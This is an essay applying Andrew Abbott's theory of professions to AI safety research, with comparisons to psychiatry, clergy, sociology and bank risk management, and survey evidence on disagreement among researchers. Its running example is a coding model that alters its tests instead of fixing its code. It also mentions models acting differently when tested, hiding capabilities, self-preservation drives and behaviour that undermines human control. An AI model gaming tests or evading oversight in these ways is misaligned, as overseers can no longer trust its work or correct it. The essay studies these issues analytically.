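# Whether AI safety has the abstract knowledge a profession needs to hold its ground

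## What Abbott requires of a profession's knowledge

AI safety is research and practice meant to prevent harm from AI systems, and here the term refers mainly to technical work on the most advanced models. Many of the people who do this work are employed by the companies that build the models, alongside colleagues whose main job is to make the models more capable. The two groups can disagree about whether a model is dangerous, how to make it less so, and whether the company should release it. Who prevails depends largely on money, law and rank, but also on expertise. Safety researchers have a stronger claim to be heard if they know something general about the problem that their colleagues do not, and if outsiders have reason to trust that knowledge.

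Andrew Abbott's *The System of Professions* (1988), a highly influential work in the sociology of professions, explains how occupations gain and lose control of a kind of work. Abbott, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, built a general theory from the history of law, medicine, librarianship and other occupations in England, France and America.

Abbott's central term is jurisdiction, an occupation's accepted claim to control a kind of work and define its problems. Doctors have jurisdiction over disease, so they decide what counts as an illness and how to treat it. Only one occupation can have full jurisdiction over a task, so the fortunes of any profession depend on what neighbouring occupations do. Abbott had sketched this argument in *Jurisdictional Conflicts* (1986), an article on lawyers that treats competition between professions as the determining fact in their history. The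 competitor need not be a profession. In that article, American lawyers compete mainly with corporations, and British lawyers with the state.

### Why licences and codes do not decide the matter

People often use a checklist of traits to decide whether an occupation is a profession. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) gives a typical list: specialised training, a commitment to public service, a higher standard of care than ordinary business expects, a code with an association to enforce it, and a licence to practise. Abbott thought such traits could not explain which occupations win when they compete. He writes, "Abstraction enables survival in the competitive system of professions." In a passage reproduced in *The professions as an object of study*, an overview of the field, he points out that beauticians have licences and estate agents have ethics codes, but both lack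 the system of abstractions they would need to redefine their problems, defend them against intruders and take over new ones, as doctors took over alcoholism and hyperactivity in children.

By abstract knowledge, Abbott means general principles, detached from particular cases, that an occupation can use to define and treat new problems. He contrasts professionals with people in a craft, who control a technique. Professionals control the knowledge that produces techniques, so they can hand a technique to others without losing control of the work.

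Abbott's argument is somewhat circular. *The system of professions*, a 2019 review that shares the title of his book, quotes his remark that his theory of professional development creates his definition of a profession. If professions are defined as the occupations that gain ground through abstract knowledge, then the claim that professions gain ground this way is true by definition. Testing it requires judging an occupation's knowledge separately from its success, by establishing what its members can explain, predict or repair before asking who listens to them.

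### Diagnosis, inference and treatment

Abbott divides professional work into diagnosis, inference and treatment. In his words, quoted in *Muscling in and Making Space*, a study of surgical care for older people, specialised knowledge allows an occupation to "classify a problem, reason about it, and take action on it".

Suppose a patient comes to a doctor with a cough, a fever and a pain on one side of the chest. The doctor first decides what counts as evidence, including the temperature and a shadow on the X-ray but probably not the patient's theory about a draughty office. She then matches the evidence to a category that medicine recognises, here bacterial pneumonia. Abbott calls the first step of this diagnosis colligation and the second classification, according to Eric's *Critique of Andrew Abbott*, a student essay that is no authority but follows the book closely and gives page references.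 In treatment, the doctor works back from the category to the patient, turning the usual remedy for pneumonia, an antibiotic, into instructions for this patient.

Professionals use inference when the category of a problem does not determine the remedy. For example, a patient may be allergic to penicillin, have weak kidneys and have already failed to improve on another drug, a combination that no standard table covers. The doctor has to reason from what she knows about bacteria, drugs and kidneys, either by ruling out options one after another or by constructing a course of action from general principles. Abbott calls inference a "purely professional act", a phrase that Mieg, de Sombre and Näf take up in *How Formality Works* (2013), which reviews two decades of research on environmental specialists in Switzerland.

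An occupation can therefore make its own work too easy. Once everybody agrees that a certain finding calls for a certain remedy, a cheaper worker can supply the remedy, and perhaps make the finding too. *Generative AI, the threat of automation and the treatment/diagnosis link*, an essay on academic work, reports Abbott's warning that "too absolute an association" between diagnoses and treatments invites demands for delegation. Nurse prescribing is an example. *Nurse prescribing of medicines in Western European and Anglo-Saxon countries* (Kroezen, van Dijk and colleagues, 2011), a review of 124 publications, describes the patient group direction, a written protocol under which nurses supply a named medicine in a defined clinical situation. A team, usually of doctors, pharmacists and nurses, writes the protocol, and in effect does the inference a single time for all the patients who fit it.

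Too little routine is also dangerous. A doctor who improvised for every case of pneumonia would be slow, hard to check and sometimes wrong. Eric records Abbott's view that rival occupations attack mainly where treatment fails. The essay also describes how professions defend themselves when they cannot treat a problem at all. They refer it to elite consultants or turn it into a puzzle for academic research, which protects the ordinary practitioner from blame, at least for a time.

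### What academic knowledge is for

Besides its practitioners, a profession has a second group, usually in universities, that works on the knowledge itself. In Abbott's theory this group's output has three uses, which *Does bibliometric research confer legitimacy to research assessment practice?* (Jappe, Pithan and Heinze, 2018) sets out.

The first use of academic knowledge is legitimation. It connects everyday practice to values that people outside the profession already hold, such as logical consistency, rationality and effectiveness. A doctor's advice carries authority partly because physiology exists as a science, even when she does not use it. The second use is research, which yields new ways to diagnose, infer and treat. The third is instruction. Teachers can pass on ordered principles to students who have not yet seen the cases, whereas a loose collection of experience has to be learned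 through apprenticeship.

A field can do well on one of these and badly on another. Jappe and colleagues studied the citation metrics that universities and funding bodies use to judge research, tracing the origins of 169 metrics proposed since 1972. Organisations on the edge of the field had contributed as many influential metrics as those at its centre, and the share of newcomers remained high. General skills, such as a knowledge of statistics, were enough to take part. The field therefore produced plenty of research but had no coherent community of specialists to back any recommendation, and commercial database providers set the standards in practice. One could dispute that openness weakens a field, since outsiders sometimes bring the best ideas. An outsider proposed the h-index, the most successful metric in the sample. The result still points to a risk for any young field of measurement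 whose methods competent people in neighbouring fields can pick up.

Jappe and colleagues explain the result using the work of Richard Whitley, a sociologist of science. Whitley held that an academic field has authority over its members when it controls the skills needed for acceptable work and the means of earning a reputation. Jappe and colleagues add that a specialist community can point to its agreement on acceptable methods when outsiders ask why they should believe it. Researchers who share methods but dispute a conclusion can at least say what evidence would settle it. If they also dispute the methods, a sceptical manager has little reason to prefer one camp's verdict to another's, or to his own.

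### How abstract, and against whom

Abbott defines professions as "exclusive occupational groups applying somewhat abstract knowledge to particular cases". *Knowledge Claims, Jurisdictional Control and Professional Status*, a study of the contest between doctors and nurses over prescribing, adopts this definition. The word "somewhat" matters because knowledge can be too abstract to support a claim. A theory that its holders cannot connect to any case looks like empty formalism, and clients cannot see what they are paying for. The essay on academic work similarly argues that opaque specialist language further damages legitimacy when nobody can show that the work is effective.

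Knowledge can also be too concrete. A set of techniques that works on one kind of case looks like a craft. Neighbouring occupations can copy it by watching, and it loses its value when the cases change. The useful level lies somewhere between too abstract and too concrete, and Abbott gives no formula for finding it.

Occupations also use abstraction against each other. In what Abbott calls reduction, one occupation claims another's problem by redescribing it as a case of something it already controls. If a child's misbehaviour is a symptom of hyperactivity, for example, it becomes a problem for doctors, and the role of the teacher or parent is to refer the child to them. The new description has to persuade outsiders. *A Disputed Hegemony*, a history of neurosurgery in the Netherlands, describes successful professions in Abbott's theory as those that convince the outside world that they can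 do the task better than others. Psychologists, economists, lawyers and accountants have all claimed business management by stretching their categories to cover it, but categories broad enough to cover everything don't exclude rival occupations.

A profession can defend itself through formalization, building layers of technical method that outsiders must master before anyone will take them seriously. In Abbott's example, no one advises an insurer on underwriting without knowing actuarial theory.

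Mieg and colleagues tested these ideas on environmental work in Switzerland, where a new profession seemed likely to emerge around 1990. Their 1997 survey of 406 specialists supported part of the theory. Competition between professions varied with reduction, and competition within a profession varied with formalization. But they had expected one profession to be closing off the core tasks, which deal directly with water, air and soil, and instead found that competition between professions was fiercest there. Twenty years later, environmental science had become a separate discipline whose language officials and companies used, while the association of environmental practitioners had joined the Swiss Society of Engineers and Architects. The field had developed its abstract knowledge without becoming an independent profession. AI safety practitioners already work among engineers, so the same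 outcome seems a more realistic danger for their field than being ignored.

### Audiences and settlements

An occupation claims jurisdiction before three audiences: the law, where legislators and courts grant exclusive rights; public opinion; and the workplace, where colleagues and managers decide from day to day who does what. A claim can succeed before one audience and fail before another, and workplace practice often departs from the official division of labour.

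A settlement is the arrangement that ends a contest over work, and most settlements give a profession less than full control. Kroezen and colleagues list five kinds of limited settlement from Abbott, and the table adds full control for comparison. The examples in the table come from their review and from Jappe and colleagues, except for the last, which is hypothetical.

| Settlement | Who controls what | Example |
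|---|---|---|
| Full control | One occupation holds the work outright | Doctors where only doctors may prescribe |
| Subordination | The dominant occupation directs the others | Nurses working under doctors |
| Intellectual jurisdiction | One group controls the knowledge and lets others practise | Nurses supplying medicines under a team's protocol |
| Division of labour | Two occupations hold separate, equal parts | Architects and engineers in building |
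| Advisory role | One occupation interprets or partly modifies what another does | Clergy interpreting the meaning of an illness |
| Client differentiation | Different groups serve different clients | One group serving companies, another serving individuals |

The advisory role is the weakest of these. Its holder has a right to comment on work that somebody else fully controls.

Knowledge does not explain every settlement. By 2011 seven of the countries that Kroezen and colleagues examined had introduced nurse prescribing, and doctors remained dominant in most of them. Nurses appeared to gain wider rights where the motive for reform was efficiency, which has little to do with how abstract their knowledge is. The 2019 review of Abbott's book concludes that the theory as a whole can indicate where occupations will fight but not who will win, because it has so many variables and no rule for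 weighing them.

Other sociologists object to treating expertise as a stock of knowledge. *Implementing AI in Radiotherapy*, a study of health professions, follows two of them, Pakarinen and Huising, in holding that expertise consists in relations between people and depends on its setting. If they are right, recognition by others is part of expertise, and one cannot assess a field from its papers alone. What the papers contain still matters, because people who defer to an expert usually believe that the advice has some basis.

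### AI safety in Abbott's terms

These AI systems are large neural networks. Developers set up a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the network performs well, rather than writing rules for its behaviour line by line, and the result can have abilities and behaviours that nobody intended. Capabilities researchers mainly work on making such systems able to do more. AI safety researchers work on several problems that training leaves open, and three branches of their work matter most here.

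Evaluation is structured testing of what a model can do or tends to do. An evaluator might check whether a model can help someone break into a computer network, or whether it behaves differently when it has signs that it is being tested. Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computation to explain or predict what it does. Researchers look for patterns in the numbers inside the model that correspond to a concept, a step of reasoning or an aim. Alignment is the work of making a model's aims and behaviour match what its developers or users intend, most often through further training that rewards some responses and discourages others.

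This report applies Abbott's terms to AI safety, which he did not write about. Evaluation and interpretability correspond to diagnosis, alignment training to treatment, and the safety case to inference. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

Suppose, for example, that a company has a model that writes software, and evaluators notice that it sometimes alters the tests that check its code instead of repairing the code. They have to decide which observations are relevant and whether the model misunderstood its instructions or has a general tendency to cheat when it can. Interpretability researchers look inside the network for signs that would distinguish the two. Someone must then reason from these findings to a decision, such as allowing the company to use the model internally if a person reviews every change. Meanwhile,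 alignment researchers train the model further to discourage the behaviour, and the evaluators test it again.

The comparison with medicine is loose in places. Capabilities researchers build the models that safety researchers examine, which has no parallel in medicine. They can therefore claim to know the models better, and they can offer a rival treatment by building the next model differently. Diagnosis and treatment also overlap, since developers can turn an evaluator's test into a training target, and a tool for reading a network's internals may also serve to change them. It is also unclear who the client is, because the company pays for the work and the public bears much of the risk.

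Even so, the vocabulary helps identify moves that would otherwise look like ordinary technical argument. A capabilities researcher who calls the cheating model a defective product, which more and better training will fix, performs a reduction by assigning the problem to product engineering. A safety researcher who says that a launch date is really a question of acceptable risk performs one in the other direction. Abbott's point about delegation also applies. If safety researchers turn their judgement into a rule that a given test score requires a given safeguard, a product manager can apply the rule without them. If they refuse to write any rules, the manager may reasonably ask what he is relying on.

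### Five tests

Abbott's theory suggests five questions to put to the evidence on AI safety.

1. **Is there general theory?** Safety researchers need principles that reach beyond one model or one failure, so that they can say something useful about a system nobody has yet examined. A long catalogue of past failures would not be enough.
2. **Does it work?** Diagnoses should identify real properties of a model, and treatments should change its behaviour in conditions other than those of the training. The comparison has to be with what simpler methods achieve.
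3. **Can it be taught?** A newcomer should be able to learn the knowledge from courses and texts, and competent people should be able to recognise competence in others. If the skill passes only from one experienced researcher to the next, it is closer to a craft.
4. **Is it distinct from capabilities knowledge?** A capabilities researcher who can do the same work just as well after a few weeks' reading has no need of a separate occupation. The knowledge may still be sound and useful, in the way that Swiss environmental science was.
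5. **Do others defer to it?** The evidence lies in decisions: who can delay a release or change a training run, and whose judgement prevails when safety researchers and their colleagues disagree. A company may also give way because of a law or the fear of a scandal, so deference alone does not show that the knowledge is good, and a safety team can be right and still lose.

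## How other occupations fared with disputed or weak knowledge

Occupations whose members disagree have not always lost their work to occupations whose members agree. Psychiatrists disagreed about the nature of mental illness for much of the twentieth century but kept control of its treatment. Railway dispatchers had a skill that worked, yet they missed their chance to take on a larger role.

### Dispatchers and clergy

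Railway dispatchers decided which trains could use which stretch of track, and in what order. Carrigan's *Generative AI and the threat to the academic profession* quotes a passage from Abbott's 1988 book that lists dispatchers, along with railway agents and railway surgeons, among the specialised occupations that have disappeared. Abbott thinks they might have survived if their knowledge had "abstracted beyond the world of the railroad". The dispatchers' central task essentially now belongs to operations research, the mathematical study of how to schedule and allocate limited resources. Unlike dispatchers, operations researchers can advise an airline or a hospital as readily as a railway.

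Abbott overstates the case a little, since American railways still employ dispatchers. But dispatchers did lose the chance to expand. He explains this entirely by how far their knowledge reached, not by disagreement. AI safety researchers could end up in the same position if they agreed on everything about today's language models and developers then switched to a different kind of system.

The clergy had the opposite problem, because theology is very general knowledge. *Religion, Psychiatry, and Problems of Everyday Life* (Abbott, 1980) uses American evidence from 1875 to 1935 to dispute the usual account, in which psychiatrists inherited the work of dealing with grief, despair and unhappy marriages from ministers. Professionals outside the clergy already handled many such problems in the nineteenth century, and psychiatry remained a tiny occupation until after the Second World War. Early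 pastoral writers also saw personal troubles as aids to salvation, so relieving them was not the main aim. Later writers proposed that ministers should interpret and manage these troubles directly, but they took their theories from psychiatry. Abbott allows that the usual account may be true "at some deep functional level", but not as a description of one group displacing another.

The clergy never had firm control of personal problems, and by the time they wanted it they were working with other people's ideas. Many people still went to them for help. Griffith and Young, writing about malpractice in pastoral counselling, cite estimates that as many as 42 per cent of people seeking help for emotional problems went first to the clergy. The figure is old, and it measures where people went, not who defined their problems. *The Development and Practice of Pastoral Counseling* sorts practitioners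 into religious counselling, pastoral mental health work and pastoral psychotherapy, and the last two labels come from the mental health professions. An AI safety team could likewise end up busy with tests whose categories came from the people building the models.

### What kept psychiatry in place

Psychiatrists disagreed about diagnosis and reasoning as well as treatment. One might trace a patient's depression to unconscious conflict and recommend years of talk therapy, while another might regard it as a brain disorder and prescribe electroshock or a drug. By Abbott's account of professional work, they therefore had little in common.

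Psychoanalysts with medical degrees and biological psychiatrists held the same licence. American courts generally wanted evidence from doctors before committing a patient to a mental hospital, and only doctors could prescribe the antipsychotic drugs that arrived in the 1950s. Psychiatrists also ran the public mental hospitals, which housed more than half a million Americans in the mid-1950s. Families, courts and the police relied on these hospitals, and no other occupation could have taken them over.

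Shared diagnostic categories also helped psychiatry, but mostly later. In 1980 the American Psychiatric Association published the third edition of its diagnostic manual, which defined most disorders by lists of observable symptoms and largely left their causes aside. Two psychiatrists with incompatible theories could now give a patient the same diagnosis, which probably helped them answer critics who called psychiatric diagnosis arbitrary. But the manual came too late to explain how the profession had survived the previous decades. The order of events suggests that law and hospitals mattered more early on, though other influences, such as the general prestige of medicine, would fit the same timing.

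Outside the hospital, psychiatrists did less well. Psychologists, social workers and ministers could also practise psychotherapy, the treatment of mental distress by talking. *The professions as an object of study* notes that Abbott gives much attention to the contest between psychiatrists and social workers. *Psychotherapy in Contemporary America* says psychotherapy is hard to define, and that a standard medical dictionary's definition was so wide that it covered brain surgery and faith healing. It also reports Frank's argument that very different techniques have important features in common, including a belief system that therapist and patient share and that gives the patient new hope. If those common features produce most of the benefit, no school can use its success with patients to show that its particular theory is right.

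Attempts to restrict psychotherapy by law had little success, according to *Who can do psychotherapy*, a guide to the field. Groups that stood to lose lobbied against the bills, and the established professions could not agree on standards of education and practice. This is the most direct evidence in any of these cases that disagreement kept an occupation from getting something it wanted.

Comparing hospitals with consulting rooms is useful because some of the same psychiatrists worked in both and had the same disagreements in each. Psychiatrists kept control of hospital work but had to share consulting-room work with other occupations. The comparison isn't a clean experiment, since hospital patients were usually more seriously ill, and it is harder to restrict who talks to unhappy people than who prescribes drugs. Still, disagreements seem to have mattered less where psychiatrists already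 controlled something that other people needed.

### Sociology and management

Sociologists have never settled on a common theory or method, and governments ask for their advice less often than they ask economists. *Ajurisdiction* (2019), a historical article on the discipline, argues that sociology's weak position outside the university did much to cause this disagreement, and was not only a result of it. The title is a new word for the absence of professional responsibility outside the university. Economists have such responsibility, and the article claims that it leads them to consolidate their theory and methods and push dissenters to the margins. Sociologists had few outside duties, so nobody forced them to choose between their many approaches.

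*Ajurisdiction* traces this partly to opportunities that American sociologists passed up. In the early twentieth century some law professors wanted to study how law worked in practice. Two sociologists joined such projects at Yale, one on business failures and another on compensation for car accident victims. The collaboration went badly. The lawyers tended to bend the figures towards the reforms they favoured, while the sociologists were prepared to wait for better evidence. When Roosevelt's New Deal expanded government work for social scientists in the 1930s, sociologists were among the last to take up this work, because they were more concerned with establishing their field as a rigorous science within universities. By the 1970s and 1980s economists had filled many of the commissions through which the government made policy.

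The article offers this history as an illustration of its concept, not as proof, and mostly leaves the comparison with economics implicit. Abbott argues instead that sociology is fragmented because sociologists cannot rule any subject out of their field and so have no boundary to organise around. Both explanations could be true. But if the article is even partly right, people in a field may disagree partly because they seldom have to make binding decisions. AI safety researchers might then agree more if companies gave them more to decide, so their present disagreement may not prove that they aren't ready to decide more.

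Sociology has survived because it has departments, undergraduate degrees and academic journals to sustain it whether or not outsiders want its advice. AI safety researchers employed by companies have no such protection.

Universities teach management to large numbers of students, but nobody needs a degree to manage. Whitley (1995), in *Academic Knowledge and Work Jurisdiction in Management*, distinguishes four ways in which fields develop skills, certify them and control jobs: craft professional, academic professional, contested academic and research based. He finds that most of the managerial skills that universities certify resemble the contested academic type. He explains this by institutional factors, including state licensing, the power of professional elites, the prestige of science and student demand, and by how much problems depend on their context. A manager with twenty years in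 one firm can plausibly say that a general theory doesn't apply there, even if many professors endorse it.

In some countries, academics did extend their control over parts of management. Whitley says they did so by developing technical skills for problems that were complex but well-bounded and general, and that involved quantitative information. Operations research fits this description, so the dispatchers had been close to one of the few parts of management where academic knowledge carries real authority. In AI safety, testing whether a model can carry out a specified kind of cyberattack looks like a problem of this type. Whether a company should release the model depends much more on context, and an executive will find it easier to dismiss a general theory there.

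### Risk managers in banks

Bank risk managers resemble AI safety researchers more closely than doctors or sociologists do. They work for the firm whose risks they assess, alongside people who earn its money by taking those risks. In *How do risk managers become influential?* (2015), Hall, Mikes and Millo followed risk managers at two UK-based banks for five years. Earlier accounting research had mostly explained the influence of such experts by their place in the organisation and their personal connections. Hall and colleagues added "toolmaking", their term for how risk managers adopt, use and rework the tools they use to communicate with other managers. These tools were central to explaining how risk managers competed for decision makers' attention, though some of their activities did not depend on tools.

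A tool in this sense might be a scoring scheme or a set of scenarios that a manager can use without mastering the theory behind it. This complicates Abbott's contrast between technique and abstraction, because people inside a company may never listen to an expert who has excellent general principles but no usable tool.

Risk managers also disagreed about method. Anette Mikes's *From Counting Risk to Making Risk Count* contrasts enthusiasts for quantitative measurement with sceptics, and describes how each group worked to define its own area of work. Risk management had nevertheless been gaining ground in banking for two decades. Her *Toolmaking in Risk Management* gives a smaller example from two Canadian organisations. Specialists were generally confused about the meaning of "risk appetite", the amount of risk an organisation is willing to accept. Two risk managers still established a working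 tool for it, the risk appetite radar, which colleagues in their organisations used without waiting for the wider field to agree.

Millo and MacKenzie's *Building a boundary object* (2007) found that as consensus formed around financial risk management systems, the accuracy and validity of their predictions became less important. One use of these systems was to calculate margin, the deposit a trader puts up against possible losses. For that purpose, it helps a great deal if everybody uses the same system, even an inaccurate one. The financial crisis began in 2007, and many banks' risk models turned out to be badly wrong.

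This is a serious warning for anyone who hopes that AI safety researchers will gain authority by standardising their methods. A test that every company runs could get them into the meeting where executives decide on a release, even if it does not show whether the model is dangerous.

### Whether vagueness can help

Some sociologists regard internal disagreement as normal in a profession. In 1961 Rue Bucher and Anselm Strauss described professions as collections of segments, groups that differ over the occupation's purpose, its methods and the clients it should serve. They rejected the picture of a profession as a community with a shared identity, values and interests. Segments form, grow and decline somewhat as social movements do. Medicine, their main example, was much less united than it looked to patients, so AI safety should not be held to a stricter standard of unity. But doctors in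 rival segments have all been through medical school and hold the same licence, and AI safety researchers have no equivalent.

Haroun Jamous and Bernard Peloille, writing about French hospitals in 1970, argued that something close to vagueness can be a source of power. They divided professional work into a technical part, which people can write down as rules and teach, and an indeterminate part, which depends on experience or talent. Professions have a high ratio of indeterminate to technical work, which protects them because outsiders cannot easily take over work that nobody can spell out. Professions tend to hand the technical part to subordinates. By the twentieth century, for example, English solicitors had passed conveyancing, the legal transfer of property and once their chief monopoly, to managing clerks whom they supervised very loosely, according to another passage from Abbott that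 Carrigan quotes.

Like some expert judgement, a charlatan's method is impossible to write down. This indeterminacy protects people whom others already trust, as patients generally trusted senior hospital doctors. A safety researcher who tells a sceptical engineer that her judgement about a model rests on experience is asking for trust she may not yet have earned.

Data science is a harder case for this objection, because it did well despite being new and vague. Robert Dorschel and Philipp Brandt argued in 2021 that ambiguity about what a data scientist is helped the occupation establish itself. *Discovering needs for digital capitalism* finds that universities and employers in the United States and Germany presented data scientists as hybrids who combine roles that usually conflict, such as technician and communicator. This distinguished them from statisticians and computer scientists, who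 seemed one-dimensional by comparison. But the vagueness also meant that managers often expected too much or too little of data scientists.

But companies hired data scientists in the hope of making money. Executives could read that hope into a vague job description, so they had little reason to insist on precision. AI safety researchers sometimes have to tell the same executives to delay a product. The executives will probably want to know exactly what the researchers have found, and if the researchers can't say, the executives have an excuse to go ahead.

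### Expertise that nobody owns

Gil Eyal, a sociologist at Columbia University, raised a more basic objection in 2013. Abbott asks which occupation controls a task. Eyal thinks what it takes to perform the task is a separate question, and he uses the word "expertise" only for that. In his account, expertise belongs to a network of people, instruments, concepts and institutions, and it can grow without any one group gaining a monopoly.

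Eyal's main case is the rise in autism diagnoses. According to The Society Pages' *Learning to see the spectrum*, he argues that the decisive changes were in relations among parents, therapists, researchers and activists, rather than in experts' knowledge or skills. Parents took an active part in diagnosing and treating their children, and doctors took parents' observations more seriously. Autism diagnoses rose with the support of this wider network, while diagnoses of childhood schizophrenia, which clinicians treated without the parents, became rarer.

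In Abbott's view, an occupation usually loses ground when it lets outsiders do its work, but Eyal's case suggests that doing so may make its methods more powerful. If capabilities researchers learned to run safety evaluations and did so routinely, AI safety researchers might lose part of their claim to a separate occupation even as safety practice improved.

The autism case may apply only partly to AI safety. Parents wanted help for their children and had good reason to report honestly what they saw. A capabilities team near a launch date may share the general aim of safety and still prefer a reassuring result. Also, when members of a network disagree about what to do, somebody must have the final say. Eyal's distinction is still a good reason not to treat a loss of exclusive control as a loss of knowledge, but it does not answer Abbott's question about control.

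### When disagreement was costly

These cases cannot establish a general rule, because they are few and sociologists chose them for being interesting. The amount of disagreement does not predict the outcomes well, and timing seems to matter more. Psychiatrists already had hospitals and legal powers when the psychoanalysts arrived, so they could withstand a long quarrel. Psychotherapists were still asking legislators for protection, and their failure to agree on standards made it easier for legislators to do nothing.

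How much disagreement harms an occupation also depends on what its members disagree about. Psychiatrists could go on disputing the causes of an illness once they had agreed on what to call it, but a dispute over who is competent does more harm. Disagreement is also more damaging when another occupation is ready to take the work. Sociologists' divisions hurt them more in Washington because economists were available, had a more unified theory and were willing to serve.

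On most of these points AI safety looks more like psychotherapy than psychiatry. Its members share no licence, the law does not generally reserve the work for them, and capabilities researchers could take it over. Disagreement is therefore likely to harm safety researchers more than it harmed psychiatrists, particularly if they disagree about what counts as competent work as well as about what causes a model's behaviour.

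## How far AI safety researchers agree, in surveys and studies of their literature

AI safety researchers could disagree in four ways about the earlier example of a model that alters the tests on its code instead of fixing the code. Some might call it an ordinary product fault outside their field. Others might consider it a safety problem but doubt that it points to any serious danger. Those who do see a danger may disagree about the remedy. Some would train the model further, while others would assume that it will keep cheating and restrict what it can access. They may also disagree about what result would show that a remedy had worked.

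Psychiatry survived long disputes over causes and treatments. A dispute over evidence is more dangerous to a profession, because researchers who disagree about what a good result looks like cannot easily tell outsiders who is good at the job.

### What the field is

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) distinguish three conceptions of the field. Under the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. A study of racial bias in hiring software therefore counts as much as a study of whether a future system could escape human control. The Catastrophic Conception restricts the field wholly or mainly to catastrophic risks from future systems. The Engineering Conception makes it a branch of safety engineering, whose practitioners identify a system's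 hazards, estimate how likely each one is, and recommend ways to reduce the overall risk. Because this conception defines the field by its method, it would exclude a philosopher who asks why an intelligent machine might seek power, even if she hoped to prevent great harm.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that people often say they hold the first idea but act on one of the others. They collect definitions from research papers, institutes and the mission statements of safety organisations. Wikipedia's article, for example, defines the field as preventing accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then adds that it is particularly concerned with existential risks. Because Harding and Kirk-Giannini chose which definitions to quote, the collection shows that the narrower usage is common among prominent people and organisations, but not how many researchers share it.

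The two philosophers want the field to adopt the Safety Conception in earnest. They think it best explains why technical work on detecting unusual inputs belongs with theoretical work on power-seeking. They also think it would bring researchers on bias, privacy and economic harm into policy discussions that now tend to leave them out. They deny that it is so broad as to be empty, because work on the legitimacy of power, on justice for people whom AI has already harmed, or on how AI might help people flourish would mostly fall outside it.

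They may well be right about which definition would reduce harm most. But their definition is a weaker basis for jurisdiction, because it defines the field by an aim that capabilities researchers can share. Any engineer who fixes a dangerous bug would be doing AI safety. The Engineering Conception names a set of methods, but safety engineers in aviation and nuclear power developed most of them and could claim the work themselves. The Catastrophic Conception gives the field a subject of its own, but nobody has yet had a full-scale case to study.

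These differences affect what researchers include when they describe the field. Arb Research, a consultancy that reviews technical AI safety every year, defines it as technical work to prevent future systems from having large unintended negative effects. It leaves out misuse and resilience (society's ability to withstand failures). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) makes resilience one of four main areas of research. It came from a conference with more than 100 contributors, with Casper and Mindermann as lead writers, and its priorities include sexual deepfakes and the effects of chatbots on mental health. A government that asked each group what AI safety researchers work on would get noticeably different answers.

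### Which dangers matter

Some of the sharpest disagreement about danger is between safety researchers and other AI experts. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 5, and their answers tended to fall into two clusters. One cluster sees AI as a controllable tool. In this view, future systems will have no goals of their own, people can switch them off if they misbehave, and talk of catastrophe is overstated. The other cluster sees AI as an agent that people may fail to control, and expects advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation.

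Safety researchers were firmly in the second cluster. They averaged 1.29 on the statement that people can always turn off AI systems that behave badly, against 2.93 for academics and 2.71 for people in industry. They averaged 1.57 on whether others overstate the catastrophic risks, against 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. The groups were closer on how to respond. About 77 per cent of all respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17 per cent thought that safety work often slows progress and wastes time.

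Safety researchers made up only 9.3 per cent of respondents to this survey. The published percentages are consistent with eight safety researchers among 86 people who stated their occupation, though the group's averages are consistent with seven. Most came from one fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the survey, so their agreement may partly reflect shared training. The wider sample may overrepresent people with strong views on AI risk, since Field emailed 1,090 people and estimates that only 10 per cent replied.

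Field also asked respondents how well they knew certain terms. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. According to the body of the paper, 21 per cent of these AI experts knew the idea well or fairly well. A table shows that 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard of it, which leaves 37 per cent who knew at least a little. The abstract understates the experts' familiarity by saying that only 21 per cent had heard of the idea.

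Even with the correct figure, most respondents did not know a concept that safety researchers regard as basic. This is less striking given that 41 per cent were equally unfamiliar with Markov random fields, a specialised statistical model used in machine learning. Field thinks that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from disagreement with it, and people who knew the terms did tend to worry more. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the view that others overstate the risks was only 0.23 in size. Being worried could also lead people to seek out the literature.

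The survey included a small experiment in which each respondent read one of four passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a magazine article that served as a baseline. Respondents' opinions barely changed, and Field could not show that any passage had an effect. The experiment does not support the expectation that capabilities researchers will change their minds once they hear the arguments, though a few minutes' reading is a weak test of what an education in the subject would do.

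A set of interviews from 2024 is more informative about safety researchers' own views, though AI has changed so much since then that the interviews are now mainly of historical interest. Euan McLean interviewed 17 safety experts for FAR.AI, a safety research organisation. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a misaligned AI taking control from people. But McLean met more opposition to this view than he had expected, and concluded that the field was more divided on important questions than outsiders might suppose. Interviews with 17 people picked by the interviewer can't show how large each camp was, but the disagreement among them makes it hard to treat the near-unanimity of Field's seven or eight as typical.

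Opinion outside the field may since have moved towards the safety researchers. By July 2026 Casper and Mindermann were reporting that behaviour that undermines human control had become a major challenge for safety testing in practice. Contributors to their document included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, all in a personal capacity. They had chosen to attend a conference on AI safety, so they aren't a representative sample of their companies' staff. But several of the statements that divided Field's respondents were about future systems, and by 2026 researchers could check some of those statements against systems in use.

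### Which agendas could work

A research agenda is a programme of work based on a particular view of what will go wrong and what would prevent it. Arb Research tried to list every active agenda in technical AI safety, using papers, forum posts and other public material from December 2024 to November 2025. It puts the total at about 70, though its list has 74 headings with at least one output, arranged in seven groups.

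| Group | Agendas | Listed outputs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box methods, which work mainly on a model's behaviour | 25 | 222 | Training a model to follow a written set of values |
| Interpretability | 14 | 202 | Breaking a model's internal activity down into recognisable concepts |
| Evaluation | 12 | 183 | Testing whether a model hides what it can do |
| Theory | 9 | 65 | Defining mathematically what an agent is |
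| Multi-agent work | 6 | 62 | Predicting how many AI systems would compete or cooperate |
| Using AI to solve the problem | 5 | 25 | Having two models debate in front of a judge |
| Safety by construction | 3 | 13 | Requiring a guarantee that an output meets a formal specification |

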